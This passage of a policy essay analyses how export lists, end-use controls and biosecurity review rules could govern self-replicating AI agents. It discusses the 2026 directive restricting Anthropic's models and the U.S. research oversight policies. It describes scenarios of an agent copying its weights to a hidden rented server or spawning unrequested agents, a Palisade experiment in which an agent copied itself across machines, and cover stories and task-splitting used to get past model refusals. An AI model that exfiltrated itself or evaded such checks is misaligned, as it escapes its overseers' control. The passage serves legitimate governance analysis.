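Weights seem better suited to a control list than behaviour, because they are stored in a file, which is a definite object. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. The new entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of a model trained with 10^26 or more "operations", as quoted by the National Law Review. Parameters meant any values learned in training. Operations included later training such as fine-tuning, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), so a model first trained with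 9.9 × 10^25 operations would be covered after another 2 × 10^24 operations.

A common estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text the model reads. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, operations, just over the 10^26 threshold.

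Exporters would have needed a licence for every country, and BIS would have denied applications by default, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), made an exception for companies based in a group of favoured countries. It also specified that weights made abroad would stay on the list even if they were fine-tuned or compressed.

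The entry was harder to check than the valve's, because an inspector can't tell from examining a file of weights how many operations went into it. The inspector could count the parameters but not the training tokens, and would have to trust the developer's records for those. The number of operations is also a less stable criterion than the valve's nickel, which resists uranium gas as well as it ever did. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that thresholds based on the scale of a model's initial training would become less effective if developers found other ways to make models more capable.

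The control did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. This is understandable, because a licence cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But it means the control also leaves out agents that run on published weights, including the Qwen agent that copied itself across four machines in the Palisade experiment. The guidelines for authorised data centres also exempted "intentional publication" of weights, without specifying whose intention counted. The drafters presumably meant the developer's, and in January 2025 they had no particular reason to consider an agent that uploads its own weights to a public site.

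The rule's storage conditions were its most useful parts for preventing exfiltration. According to AGORA's copy, companies relying on the exception for weights had to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. They also had to review every interface that gave access to the weights and limit its output rate to what its legitimate function required. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at that rate, the interface had to be narrow and well defined, such as one for querying the model.

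A one-terabyte file takes six months to transfer at about 63 kilobytes per second. A company can measure a channel's transfer rate and enforce this limit without knowing whether a thief, a careless engineer or an agent is at the other end. The limit would also interfere with a nightly backup, which has to move the whole file in hours. The rule dealt separately with transfers of weights by authorised data centres, setting conditions on the receiving facility's location, operator and security, so the drafters still had to decide which destinations were acceptable.

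Nobody knows how well this would have worked. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. GAO concluded a year later that the department had adopted a policy of not enforcing the rule but had not yet rescinded it. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the implementing regulations and confirmed that BIS had never enforced them. The change took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

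By then the department had restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models by a different method, a directive to that one company in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe the directive in *Sovereign by necessity?* and consider frontier models hard to control through conventional export law.

### The five cases under a list

Suppose a drafter writes an entry for replication in the style of the intrusion software controls. The entry covers any operation in which an agent loads a capable model onto a machine that wasn't already running it and starts a copy that answers requests. A second version borrows from the cybersecurity exception and exempts operations that the machine's owner has permitted. The table compares both versions with 4E091, assuming that the rule was in force, that the company is American and keeps all its own servers in the United States, and that its closed model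 is above the threshold.

| Case | Functional entry | With a release for the machine owner's permission | Entry 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: extra copies in the company's cluster | Covered | Released | No export |
| B: nightly backup to a second account | Not covered, as nothing starts | Not covered | Export if the second account stores data abroad |
| C: unrequested new agent on company servers | Covered if the server wasn't already running the model | Released | No export |
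| D: copy on an outsider's machine during a test | Covered | Released only if the outsider agreed | Export if the machine is abroad and the weights go with the copy |
| E: hidden copy on a rented server | Covered | Released | Export if the server is abroad |

The functional entry covers both A and E, as the task-type rule did. It improves on that rule by excluding the backup, but only because the drafter chose "starts a copy" as one of the features. So the entry also would not cover an agent that moved weights to an outside server and left them there for an accomplice to run.

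The second version handles Case D sensibly but permits Case E, the worst of the cases, because the cloud provider owns the machine and willingly rented it out. A hacker usually acts without permission from the target's owner, but the agent in Case E acts without permission from the company that runs it. Nothing about the server, the file or the transfer shows that the company never agreed.

Entry 4E091 applies to transfers across borders, which is natural for export control, but crossing a border is a poor measure of danger. If the agent in Case E had rented its server in Virginia, it would have exported nothing, while the approved backup in Case B might need a licence exception because the company's second account was in Dublin. A domestic law could instead require permission for every transfer of listed weights outside registered facilities. This would be a reasonable rule against exfiltration.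 The list would identify the files covered, and the register of facilities would determine which transfers needed permission.

Replication is harder to define in a control list because an agent's action has a time, a place and an effect, but few lasting features that someone could measure beforehand. Officials also couldn't license each copy when a busy service starts new ones within minutes. They would have to issue standing permissions, which would need conditions about machines and approvals that the list couldn't supply.

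A list would suit tools built specifically for replication. Drafters could list software specially designed to let an agent find machines, install itself and restart its copies without an operator, much as the Wassenaar states listed systems for delivering intrusion software. Ordinary deployment tools could be exempt if their developers had kept records showing that they built the tools for general use. This might hinder someone who wanted to sell a replication kit, but it would do little about a capable agent with a command line, which can assemble what it needs from ordinary deployment tools.

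## End-use controls: defining the danger by who will use a thing and for what

A 4 mm valve falls outside export-control entry 2A226 and usually ships without a licence. But if the exporter learns that the buyer wants it for a secret uranium enrichment plant, the exporter needs a licence. This rule, called a catch-all control, applies to unlisted items and depends on the customer rather than the item. A similar rule for AI agents would depend on who ends up with a copy an agent made and what they will do with it, rather than on how the agent made it, since an inspector can learn little from the method.

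### What the exporter has to know

Part 744 of the US export regulations contains the catch-all controls. BIS tells exporters to check whether any of the forbidden uses or users applies to a planned shipment. The uses include work on missiles and on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, as well as some supercomputers and chip factories. The users include everyone on the Entity List, which names organisations whose activities BIS considers contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

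The rule on military intelligence is a typical example, and it later became important for AI. Under BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, exporters need a licence for any item subject to American export rules if they know it is going to a military-intelligence use or user in China, Russia or eight other countries. A dealer who knows that a crate of ordinary laptops is going to Cambodia's General Department of Research and Intelligence must apply for a licence, and BIS starts from a presumption of denial.

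BIS names intelligence bodies in all ten countries. For users inside those countries, the names are only examples, so an exporter must judge whether an unfamiliar institute does intelligence work for an army. Kaplow's term for this kind of test is a standard. For users anywhere else, the list is complete and the exporter can look up the name, which makes it a rule in his terms.

"Knowledge" is broader than certainty. The definition, which has been in the regulations since 1996, includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. The blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, which quotes the definition, paraphrases the standard as "What did you really think was happening?" BIS infers awareness of a high probability from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

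Exporters therefore have to judge how other people plan to use their goods. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* tells them to look for "red flags", such as a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer who turns down routine installation, or a freight company listed as the final destination. An exporter who notices a red flag must inquire about it. If there is an innocent explanation, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the exporter should drop the sale or report the facts to BIS.

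Without a red flag, the exporter may believe what the customer says and has no general duty to check it. But a firm must not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to stop customers from discussing how they will use the product. BIS can also treat one employee's knowledge as the whole firm's. The guidance doesn't mention AI agents, which now handle some orders, but a company that sent awkward customers to an agent so that no person would hear their plans would be blinding itself in much the same way.

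The European Union (2021) distinguishes more finely between degrees of knowledge. Article 4 of Regulation 2021/821 covers unlisted items for use in weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for illegally exported military goods. Article 5 covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items for use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, official guidelines on Article 5 say that being "aware" implies positive knowledge, a narrower standard than the American definition.

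| What the exporter has | American military-intelligence rule | EU Articles 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from the authorities | Needs a licence | Needs an authorisation |
| Positive knowledge | Needs a licence | Must notify the authorities, who decide |
| Awareness of a high probability | Needs a licence | Depends on national law |
| Grounds for suspicion | Must look into the red flags first | Depends on national law |

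A European Union notice (2026) lists the countries that have extended Article 4 to cases where an exporter only suspects a use it covers. An exporter in one of these countries may need an authorisation for a sale that a competitor across the border could make without one.

In October 2024, three years after the EU adopted Article 5, SIPRI reported that authorities had made only limited use of it, probably in part because exporters were unsure how to apply it. A vulnerability scanner, for example, helps a company test its own defences and helps an attacker find a way in. Businesses had asked for case studies, but the guidelines contained none. The rule can become clearer with use. If all member states agree that essentially identical transactions need an authorisation, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations, so individual judgements gradually produce a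 list.

### Signatures and inspections

An exporter who applies for an individual EU authorisation must normally supply an end-use statement. In it, the customer typically states who will use the item, where and for what, and often promises not to pass it on. This won't stop a determined liar, but if the statement turns out to be false, officials can cut off further sales without first working out what the customer was actually planning.

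After shipment, officials can also visit the customer's premises to check whether the machine is at the location given in the paperwork. If American officials cannot confirm that a customer is genuine, BIS can put that customer on the Unverified List, which brings conditions on further exports.

Inspection works well for a machine tool, which can only be in one place. If an inspector finds licensed model weights on the right server, the customer may still have copied them elsewhere. The inspector could ask for the server's access logs, but the customer keeps those logs and could alter them.

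### The letter of 12 June

An agency can avoid arguments about what an exporter knew by telling the exporter about the risk directly. Under the military-intelligence rule, BIS may notify a single company that specific exports need a licence because they pose an "unacceptable risk" of a forbidden use or of diversion to one. This notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, and the company must stop any goods already on their way. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The department doesn't publish the letters, though broader public restrictions often follow.

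On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received such a letter about its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including its own employees, access to them without a licence. NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which is based on Bloomberg's copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

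*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after it refused.

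Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes something much smaller. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The think tank R Street quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the testers were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". The two accounts are closer than they sound, because a model has to find flaws to fix them, and an attacker could use the same findings. The sides disagreed mainly about how serious the flaws were and how much Fable added to what attackers already had.

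The legal basis fitted the order badly. The letter cited the military-intelligence rule, which concerns ten countries, yet the order applied equally to a hospital in Norway and an intelligence officer in Moscow. The letter also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies in the 2018 export control statute. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

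There is a respectable argument for such a broad order. An intelligence officer would be unlikely to open an account in the agency's name, and could use a front company in a friendly country. If Anthropic could not tell such customers from genuine ones, a narrower order might have stopped none of them. Rozenshtein points out that a blanket ban would need this kind of precautionary justification, which would depend on whether Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, and the two sides disputed that. Accepting the argument also means giving up the end-use test, because officials who treat every foreign customer as a possible spy no longer distinguish between customers by what they will do.

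### Eighteen days

The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to the organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. The annex included American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left Fable 5 restricted. The relaxed order was closer to a real end-use control, since officials had at least looked at who would receive the model.

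On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic said Fable would return worldwide the next day. In return, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the company had promised to look for security risks and address them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. The settlement therefore relied on Anthropic to monitor how people used the models, rather than on a licence for each buyer.

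Critics objected more to how the government used this power than to its having it. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked for the evidence and criteria behind the order in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether officials had tested those models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Other developers needed the answers too, because they could not tell from the government's private letter to Anthropic whether their own models met the criteria for such an order.

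At a July House hearing covered by S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that ordinary licences do. He added that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters rather than public rules that apply equally to everyone.

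The government's strongest argument is the need for speed, since the intrusion software rule took eight years and a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in days. A red line might well need an emergency power like this to back it up. But the letter could not serve as a red line, because it set a limit for one company without specifying what would put another company over it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a standard way of evaluating such risks and proportionate remedies. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* raises the longer-term concern that buyers who cannot rely on American models will turn to other suppliers, even inferior ones.

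### Is using a model exporting it?

In his order, Lutnick also assumed that a person who sends a prompt from abroad and gets an answer has received an export, though the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. For users inside the United States, the government had to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as an export to that person's country.

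Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that answering a prompt is a release of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release if it doesn't reveal the technology, and a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. Mayer Brown adds that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS told companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

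The government has two possible replies. One is that a patient user can extract much of what a model's weights contain through distillation, which means asking the model a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet BIS doesn't treat handing over the runnable version as a deemed export. If the possibility of laborious extraction makes no difference there, it is hard to see why it should for a chatbot.

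The other reply is that some of the answers are controlled technology. Rozenshtein explains that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which might include an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool. This theory is more promising because the answer does reach the user. However, it would justify controlling particular answers better than banning a whole model, and the letter didn't identify the controlled items.

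Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company was an Anthropic customer and had built its platform on Fable. It argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers and asked the judge to set it aside (The Next Web, 2026). A week later Lutnick withdrew the order, which removed most of what the company wanted a ruling on. BIS addressed part of the wider question in November with its interim rule on remote access to advanced chips.

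Whether remote use counts as an export determines which copies of an agent an end-use rule could cover. Suppose an agent copies its scaffold to a server in Toronto, and the new copy sends its prompts to weights in Virginia. If remote use is an export, the copy in Toronto may need a licence, but so may every ordinary agent that a Canadian company runs on an American model. If it is not, the rule applies only to copied weights. That would be a reasonable limit, since the developer can still shut down a copied scaffold by closing its account.

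### China's draft catalogue

China's commerce ministry took the opposite view of remote use when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces, websites or apps. A foreign company could therefore keep using a Chinese model over the internet but might not be able to have it installed in its own data centre. Public comment closed on 15 November. Meanwhile, exporters must register certain transfers.

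The draft also defines some agents by what they serve. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would ban exporting core technologies for agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government affairs. An analyst quoted in the article praised the catalogue for combining regulation with end use.

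The Chinese end-use test is unusual because it depends on the agent's job in China rather than on what the foreign recipient would do with it. This makes it much easier to apply, since an official can check a contract to see whether an agent works for the defence ministry and doesn't need to guess at anyone's plans. But the test is better at protecting secrets than at preventing a runaway copy. An agent that runs an online shop may be just as good at copying itself as one that looks after a power grid, yet it would fall outside this part of the catalogue. However, the ministry said it also wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software autonomously.

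The Chinese draft would not cover technology already in the public domain, including through open-source releases. So, like the American entry on weights, it would not stop an agent from downloading a published model.

### Checking customers instead of shipments

AI companies have begun to apply their own end-use controls, giving risky abilities only to customers they have checked. On the day Anthropic got permission to offer Mythos 5 to listed organisations, OpenAI announced that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal.

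Evžen Wybitul makes the general case for such checks in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). The same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it and why. A safety system based only on the question will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones, however carefully its designers tune it. Wybitul proposes that the company verify users' credentials, such as an affiliation with a research institute, and that a classifier sort the model's outputs into risk categories, such as advanced virology. The system would give an answer only if the user's credentials matched its category, so a virologist would get help that an anonymous user wouldn't.

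Because a separate monitor may be too weak to understand what a stronger model has written, Wybitul suggests building the classifier from small modules trained inside the model itself. Each module would be responsible for one category of knowledge, and its activity would be used to detect when an answer draws on that category. This design is theoretical, and the paper leaves open how companies should verify people and which categories they should use.

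Checking credentials is clearly better than judging the prompt alone, because forging an affiliation takes more work than inventing a cover story like those that got past Qwen's refusals in the Palisade experiments. But a credential is evidence of who someone is, and only indirectly of what they will do. A verified virologist could have bad intentions, or someone else could have taken over the account.

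The best-known case of users lying about their purpose is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in its November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

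The case is a decisive objection to relying on what users say about themselves. It is a weaker objection to Wybitul's proposal, because nobody had verified the supposed security firm, and a system that demanded proof might have turned the operators away. But a well-funded state can found a real security firm, get it verified and then misuse the account. Splitting up the work can also make each task look like routine security work to the classifier. The company must then either let the tasks through or demand credentials for all such work, including from the many defenders who don't belong to any recognised institution. Anthropic found the campaign by noticing suspicious activity and investigating it, which is more like a check after shipment than a licence.

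*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes a broader shift in these developments, from controlling items such as weights and chips to controlling who may use them and for what. Companies then have to monitor users, judge their intentions and step in when something looks wrong. Reddie worries that this makes private firms the gatekeepers of strategically important technology, even though their commercial interests don't always match the public's. A company has an obvious financial reason to overlook warning signs when the customer is large.

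Verified access also works poorly for replication. A company could reasonably demand credentials before letting an agent break into machines. But deploying a model is so routine that the company would have to verify most of its business customers, and each of them would then have an agent with the skills to copy itself. Vetting the engineer also doesn't address the worry about replication, which is that the agent will do something the engineer never asked for.

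### When the agent is its own customer

An end-use rule for replication would require someone to establish, before an agent is copied, who will receive the copy and what they will use it for. This gives sensible answers in Cases A and B. The extra copies in the company's own cluster will answer customers' questions, and the nightly backup stays with the company that owns the weights. The answer is the same if the second account is in Dublin, although that location was enough to make the backup an export under entry 4E091. If the backup went to a contractor instead, the company could ask for a signed statement and later inspect the contractor's systems.

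The end-use test is most useful in Case D, where the agent puts a copy of itself on an outsider's machine during a security test. The company would need the owner's agreement, and would also have to consider what the owner receives. If the agent copies the weights as well as the scaffold, a client who agreed to the security test ends up with a working model on its server. The client's permission makes the attack legitimate, but the company would still have to decide whether the client should have the weights and whether it must delete them afterwards.

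In Case C, where the agent starts a new agent on the company's servers without asking, no outsider receives anything. The end user is nominally the company, and the end use is whatever the new agent will do. Only the agent that started it can describe that use in advance. The first agent could write a good end-use statement, but if the statement were false, nobody could fine that agent or refuse to sell to it again.

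A catch-all fails more completely in Case E, because the agent that sends the weights to a rented server will also use them there, making it both exporter and customer. A catch-all depends on an exporter who is separate from the customer and has something to lose by ignoring signs of misuse. The company has plenty to lose, but it doesn't know that the copy exists. Under the American definition of knowledge, it would probably have a good defence unless it had ignored earlier signs that its agents were renting servers.

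The firm that rents out the server does have a customer to check. In January 2025, alongside the control on weights, BIS added a red flag for cloud providers whose customers were training models that the control covered. If the customer's headquarters or parent company was outside a group of favoured countries, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. The red flag lost its purpose when BIS abandoned the control, but the idea could be adapted. A provider could ask which person is responsible for any order large enough to run an advanced model.

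This would help most if the agent had opened an account in an invented name. The provider could be suspicious of a new customer with no business history and no person willing to speak on the phone, as an exporter would be of the bakery that wants lasers. It would help less if the agent ordered the server through the company's existing account. The provider would see no red flag, because the customer would be a real AI company with a normal need for computing power and a record of paying its bills.

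The provider could still catch the order by confirming it with the company, using a contact the company had registered beforehand rather than one the agent supplied. This would slow down large orders somewhat, and a person at the company would have to read the request, since another agent might approve it. But the agent could look for a provider that doesn't ask. And if it broke into a machine, as the agents did in the Palisade experiments, there would be no seller to check anything.

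## Biosecurity oversight: defining dangerous research by its foreseeable result

Under an end-use rule, a company can argue in its defense that it didn't know what its agent was going to do. That defense would be weaker under the American rules on dangerous biological research, which depend on what competent scientists would have expected before the work began. Biologists needed such a test because, like engineers who deploy AI models, they use the same methods for dangerous and ordinary work.

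### The bird flu papers

In 2011, research teams in the Netherlands and the United States announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. The natural virus had killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to learn whether it could start a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape or that someone would use the papers to recreate it. A federal advisory board first wanted the journals to leave out details, but in March 2012 it supported publishing revised papers in full. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, researchers voluntarily halted their H5N1 work during the dispute and resumed in early 2013.

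A rule about laboratory methods could not have picked out these experiments. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) explains that "gain of function" ordinarily refers to standard genetic techniques that virologists have used for decades, including in vaccine work. People later applied the term to the much smaller set of experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) makes the same complaint about the term. A ban on handling H5N1 would have been just as crude, since laboratories also need the virus to develop tests and vaccines.

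The two teams' work stood apart because of its result. But by the time the public heard about it, the teams had already made the virus and written the papers. A useful rule had to identify such an experiment by its likely result before anyone performed it.

### Two decades of definitions

In 2004, the US National Academies report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* proposed a list of seven "experiments of concern" as a starting point. It defined them by their results, whatever the method used. The experiments would make a vaccine ineffective or make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, more harmful, more transmissible, able to infect new hosts, harder to detect, or usable as a weapon.

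In March 2012, during the H5N1 dispute, the government adopted a similar list of seven effects for research that it funds. It applied the list only to research on 15 named pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. A 2014 policy made universities and other institutions responsible for identifying such work. Requiring research to match both lists made the first step easy, because scientists whose organism wasn't among the 15 could stop there, but it also left out dangerous experiments on any other organism. Guidance in 2017 added a separate review for work on likely pandemic pathogens. COGR, an association of research institutions, describes that review as much narrower in scope than what came next.

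The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) replaced all three. Its Category 1 combined a longer list of agents with a list of nine effects. Category 2 had no fixed list, and covered work on any pathogen if scientists could reasonably anticipate that the work would produce one with "enhanced pandemic potential". Pandemic potential depends on how much damage a pathogen could do, which can change even if the pathogen doesn't. In its guidance, the US Government treated the original Covid virus as having pandemic potential in early 2020 but not in May 2024, when people had vaccines and some immunity.

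Scientists never had to follow the 2024 policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which ordered officials to replace the policy within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order defined this as research that could have significant consequences for society and that would "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes. This definition didn't cover outcomes that were only anticipated, so it excluded scientists who weren't seeking a more transmissible virus and hadn't yet made one, even if their experiment was likely to produce one.

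The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July, more than ten months late. Its ban also covers research with "a substantial risk of achieving" one of the outcomes. Research that could produce one may still get federal money if reviewers find that it doesn't meet the stricter definition.

| Policy | Organisms covered | Link between the work and the harmful result |
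|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | 15 named agents and toxins | Produces it, aims at it, or "reasonably anticipated" to produce it |
| 2024, Category 1 | A longer list | Produces it, or "reasonably anticipated" to |
| 2024, Category 2 | Any that has pandemic potential or would gain it | Produces it, or "reasonably anticipated" to |
| 2025 order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seeks or achieves it |
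| 2026, banned | Any biological agent | Seeks it, achieves it, or has a substantial risk of achieving it |
| 2026, reviewed | Any biological agent | "Could potentially" produce it |

The 2026 ban is worded as a prohibition, but in Kaplow's terms it is a standard. Its introduction describes research that nobody should undertake "in any circumstance", yet in a footnote to the definition the drafters tell readers to weigh the benefits of work on medical products against the possible harm to society. Officials may therefore have to compare harms and benefits before they know whether the ban applies. The drafters also left "substantial risk" undefined, although that phrase separates the banned projects from those that reviewers can allow.

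### Who anticipates what

The 2024 policy defines "reasonably anticipated", and the 2026 policy reuses that definition for "has the potential". An outcome counts if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it "to occur with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes they would think technically possible but highly unlikely.

The lead scientist makes the first assessment. According to the 2024 guidance, they don't have to consult a panel, but they must consider the range of views that other experts would probably hold. The evidence includes published results from similar experiments and the hypothesis under test, because a scientist testing whether a change helps a virus spread has already identified faster spread as a possible result.

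The likelihood can be well below 50%. For example, the guidance requires review of an influenza experiment that would most likely weaken the virus but that experts believe could make it more transmissible. Scientists must make the assessment when they write the proposal and keep it up to date throughout the project. If a result surprises them, they must stop and report it.

This standard is stricter than the exporter's duty in two ways. BIS asks whether the exporter was aware of a high probability, but a scientist who honestly never thought of a danger has still made a mistake if competent colleagues would have seen it. The probability can also be much lower. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, what is prohibited depends on purpose, but here a good purpose doesn't exempt anyone from review.

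Whether an experiment needs permission depends on what experts would expect beforehand, not on how it turns out. In 2022 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rebuked Boston University for not seeking permission before its scientists altered the Covid virus. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022), the altered strain turned out to be less lethal than the original. That result doesn't determine whether the scientists should have asked first.

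### Review and its penalty

Under the 2026 policy, a lead scientist must state in writing, before applying for federal money, whether the project meets either definition. An official at the institution certifies the application. If the project might meet one of the definitions, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts make an initial assessment of its risks and benefits. If the funder is interested, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan, which includes safeguards, such as limits on laboratory access, and changes to the experiments. A single independent body then reviews the project within 90 days where practicable, or 30 in urgent cases. The committee checks at least once a year that the scientists are following the plan.

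Scientists who find that their work may meet the definition of banned research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their institution can lose current funding and up to five years of future funding. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance affects whether the government pays them, so lying exposes them to the law on defrauding the government. The independent body may audit up to 25% of the statements that a project raises no concern, which matters because a project wrongly assessed at first may never reach the committee.

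Losing federal funding is a serious threat to a university laboratory but not to a company with private investors. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Most AI companies would be in the same position, so a regulator would need to threaten to withhold something they do depend on, such as permission to deploy a model.

### Do reviewers agree?

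There is little evidence on how consistently institutions would apply the 2024 policy. In October of that year, Gillum and colleagues brought 45 biosafety officers, researchers and compliance staff to Reno for two days to discuss it. These were the kind of people who would have had to run the reviews. They supported the policy's goals but found its language so open that two institutions could apply the same rules very differently. Some said they did not know how to apply it at all. The workshop collected opinions but did not have participants classify the same set of proposals, so it did not measure how often they would disagree.

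The number of flagged projects has also varied widely. Reason (2025) reports that the earlier federal panel for risky pathogen research reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged. After the 2025 order, officials paused 40 projects, about half on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

These figures don't show how many dangerous experiments there were. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the health department doesn't consistently disclose how it weighs risks and benefits, or how many projects involve these pathogens. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus for clarity but criticised its secrecy. Without such information, outsiders can't tell whether a panel with few cases is working well or missing most of the experiments it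 should review.

### Too broad and too narrow

The American Society for Microbiology thinks the 2026 definitions are too broad. It warns that shutting down the research they cover would make it harder to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). The tuberculosis projects are a good example of how broad the definitions are, because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. Some of the paused work concerned antibodies and had no direct link to a pathogen.

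The government replied in a VOA editorial that it would continue to support research on vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because scientists who develop a drug may need to study how a pathogen becomes resistant to it, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. They could argue that the medical benefit outweighs the risk, but they would have to do a lot of paperwork before learning whether reviewers agreed.

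Other critics think oversight misses too much. Reason describes their complaint that funding agencies such as NIH would still have decided which experiments deserved tougher scrutiny under the 2024 policy. An agency may be reluctant to find problems in research it wants to fund. The 2026 policy deals with part of this by creating the independent body. It also drops the list of organisms, so it covers work on unlisted pathogens. But its drafters acknowledge that stopping privately funded work would take new legislation.

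Lipsitch said officials could implement the 2026 policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The 2024 design seems better in this respect because most scientists could have checked a list, and only the rarer pandemic cases would have depended entirely on a forecast.

### Screening DNA orders

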